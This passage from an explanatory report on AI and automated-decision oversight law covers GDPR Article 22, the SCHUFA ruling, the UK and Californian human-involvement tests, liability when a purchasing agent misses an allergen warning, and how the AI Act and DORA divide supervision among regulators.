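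Whoever writes these clauses will largely decide what "effective" oversight means in practice. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the drafting process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Until the clauses are finished, companies can use the draft's headings as a checklist or consult the *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

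### When a score counts as the decision

The lender already has duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly agrees. If it relies on a contract or the person's agreement, it must let them obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The fine for a breach can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

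The AI Act requires a human overseer for a high-risk system no matter who makes the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to decisions with real human involvement. Article 22 therefore gives companies a reason to add a person who does very little, which is one of the problems Green found in oversight policies.

Courts can disregard a human reviewer who has little real influence on a decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had cut off drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the human role was not much more than symbolic.

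In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it supplied the score but the bank made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get a proper answer from either company, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

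The judgment matters to any AI company that sells scores to lenders, landlords or employers, because the company may be making a legal decision about every person it scores. The Court did not set a figure for how often a lender must depart from a score to avoid drawing strongly on it, and agreement with the score is, by itself, poor evidence of whether the lender does so. A lender that wants to prove that its loan officers judge each case for themselves needs records of what they looked at and, ideally, of deliberately planted errors that they caught.

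In a later case about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet, the Court ruled in February 2025 that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to reword Article 22 so that companies could more easily rely on the contract exception. It is worth checking the proposal's status before designing a process around the article.

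### The British and Californian tests

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Companies may now make most significant decisions by machine alone, as long as they tell the person, hear their objections and provide human intervention on request. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

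California's privacy regulator has a rule on technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decisions about jobs, housing, education, healthcare and lending, although much of the data that banks hold falls under federal law instead. Businesses must give notice before using the technology and usually let people opt out or appeal to a person. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

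| | EU (GDPR, Article 22) | UK (since February 2026) | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of human involvement | Whether the decision rests solely on automated processing, including a score that someone else draws strongly on | Whether a person had "meaningful" involvement, considering how far the decision relied on profiling | Whether a person can interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision |
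| If nobody was sufficiently involved | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies | The decision is usually lawful, with safeguards | The business must give notice and usually an opt-out or appeal |
| Maximum penalty | €20 million or 4% of turnover | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional |

The Californian sums are small per violation but can add up. If a company wrongly handled 10,000 applicants and each counted as a violation, the total could reach about $27 million.

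A recruiter who receives 200 rejections a day from an AI agent and sees only a ranking and a "confirm" button would fail California's test, because they review no other information, and would probably fail the other two. If the recruiter has the applications, time to read them and the power to change the result, the employer should pass all three tests, although a company that supplied the ranking could still face a SCHUFA-style claim in the EU.

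California's version is the easiest to check, because an auditor can look for each part separately. Britain's leaves more for the regulator and the courts to decide, though ministers can define "meaningful" further. None of the three requires the person to catch any errors, so a recruiter could satisfy them all by reading every application carefully and still agreeing with every wrong ranking.

### Who pays when several companies were involved

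The AI Act provides for fines but not compensation. A person or company seeking compensation has to use contract law, negligence or product liability, depending on the kind of loss.

Suppose a software company provides a purchasing agent to the food manufacturer. The agent switches to a cheaper sauce and overlooks a nut warning in the supplier's data sheet. A manager approves the order. The pizzas go on sale without an allergy label, and a customer spends a week in hospital, at a cost of €30,000 in lost earnings and medical bills. A supermarket destroys stock worth €400,000.

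**The customer** has the strongest claim. Under product liability, the manufacturer has to pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was careful, so the manager's approval makes no difference. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive keeps that rule and extends it to software, including AI. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it treats software on its own as a product. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there cannot simply rely on the new directive against a private company and has to use national law.

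The customer could also sue the agent's provider, but would have to prove that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the illness. The revised directive makes this easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible. It can presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A high-risk system without the stop function required by Article 14 might break such a rule. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

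If the manufacturer and the provider are both liable, the customer can collect the whole €30,000 from either, and the two then settle between themselves how much each pays. No contract between them can reduce what the customer receives.

**The supermarket** cannot claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes property used solely for business. It would sue the manufacturer for breach of contract, because the pizzas were not what it had ordered. The manufacturer could not defend itself by blaming its software, since it promised to supply safe food and chose to have a software agent buy the ingredients.

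The manufacturer would then try to recover the money from the provider, and their contract would probably decide how much it gets. Software suppliers often limit their liability to a year's fees. If the agent costs €60,000 a year, the manufacturer might pay out €430,000, recover €60,000 and bear the other €370,000. It should negotiate a higher limit for the few failures that could do great damage, or insure against them. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers about information and technical access, but leaves them to agree on who pays.

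Negligence covers people who have no contract with each other. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the loss. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that reasonable care requires a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. This is nearly the same as the earlier test of when a review is worth doing, so a company would look careless if it skipped a review that passed that test. Courts do not apply the formula mechanically, but it is a good reason for a company to keep the calculations behind its approval gates.

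An employer is generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, so a claimant would normally sue the manufacturer rather than the tired manager. Test results can help or hurt the employer. If a test with seeded errors showed that managers missed 60% of bad orders, and the company did nothing, the results would be strong evidence for a claimant. That may tempt companies not to test, but a court could also treat failing to test an important safeguard as careless.

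The bakery from the storm example would probably recover nothing. Its loss was purely financial, which product liability excludes. English courts rarely allow a negligence claim for such a loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. The haulier and food manufacturers had never dealt with the bakery's owner. The owner has a contract with the lender, but loan agreements commonly let the lender cut a credit limit. Better logs would let the owner trace what happened but would not give them a legal claim.

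The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Negligence law therefore still varies between EU countries, which makes cross-border losses harder to price or insure.

### Who regulates a system used in several industries

The AI Act divides supervision between the EU and its member states, and two companies using the same agent may have different supervisors.

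| Company | Main supervisor under the amended act |
|---|---|
| An AI company that built both the agent and its underlying model | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| A bank that provides its own credit system | The national financial supervisor |
| The maker of a safety system for an electricity grid | A national authority, even if it also built the underlying model |
| A food manufacturer that uses an outside company's agent | A national authority |

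The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. A national authority that suspects a company the office supervises can request an investigation, and the amended act gives the office up to four months to say whether it will open one. That is reasonable for a complaint about poor design but too slow when an agent is causing harm. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

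Finance has gone furthest in supervising shared suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, European supervisors can designate a technology company as critical to the financial system. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes. A company that withholds information can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. Companies don't have to accept the recommendations. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using a company, but this is hard to do if the banks have no alternative supplier.

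Britain has a similar regime. Its rules on testing, incident reports and recovery took effect in January 2025, but they bind a supplier only after the Treasury designates it. A year later the Treasury had designated no suppliers, and a parliamentary committee pressed it to act.

Under both regimes, supervisors look at suppliers from the point of view of finance. A supervisor may learn that thirty banks use one AI model, but has no reason to find out that the country's hauliers and food manufacturers use it too. A fault in the model could disrupt deliveries, raise prices and distort the banks' credit decisions on the same morning, while each regulator would see a modest problem in its own industry.

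The United States has no general federal law that requires human oversight of automated decisions, but some sector laws apply to them. A lender that cuts one business's credit limit usually has to give its reasons, at least on request, so a bakery company in Ohio has a right to an explanation that a similar company in the EU may lack. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and called for a single national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's rules stand unless Congress or a court sets them aside.

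China regulates AI by type of service, with separate rules for recommendation algorithms and generative AI, so an agent that writes, recommends and buys could fall under several sets of rules at once. Its Personal Information Protection Law gives people the right to an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and the right to refuse one made by a machine alone. Amendments to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for closer monitoring of AI risks but do not specify what a person overseeing an agent must do.

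### One authority or several

A cross-sector authority that received incident reports from every industry could notice patterns the bakery's regulators would miss, such as a bank, a haulier and a food manufacturer all reporting odd behaviour on the day one provider updated its model. It could also pool expertise. Few people know how to investigate an AI agent, and if a dozen regulators competed to hire them, each would probably end up with too few. Companies would benefit from a single definition of terms such as "meaningful" involvement, because they would not have to run separate review processes for privacy and credit law.

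But a general authority would know less about the decisions. A regulator needs experience of share trading to know that a five-second pause can help, and of air traffic to know that controllers can safely shut down a planning system if they have four hours of stored data. Sector regulators already have the power to act. California's motor vehicle department can limit the size of a robotaxi fleet, and the US market regulator penalised Knight Capital without a law about AI. A new body would need years to acquire such powers, and in the meantime companies would argue about which regulator was in charge.

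Having several regulators also means that if one misjudges a risk or grows too close to the companies it supervises, another may still object. But each can assume another is dealing with a problem, as two overseers in the same company might.

Sector regulators seem better suited to deciding what a system may do, and a cross-sector body to finding out what went wrong. America's National Transportation Safety Board already works in a similar way. It investigates aviation, shipping, rail, pipeline and road accidents and can compel people to provide evidence, but it does not license anyone and its recommendations are not binding. A similar body for automated decisions could demand records from the supermarket, the manufacturer, the freight exchange and the bank, and publish what it found. It would also need a list of the suppliers that different industries share, which the finance regimes have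 begun to compile only for their own sector. Sector regulators would then decide whether to change their rules. The disadvantage is that any of them could ignore the body's advice.
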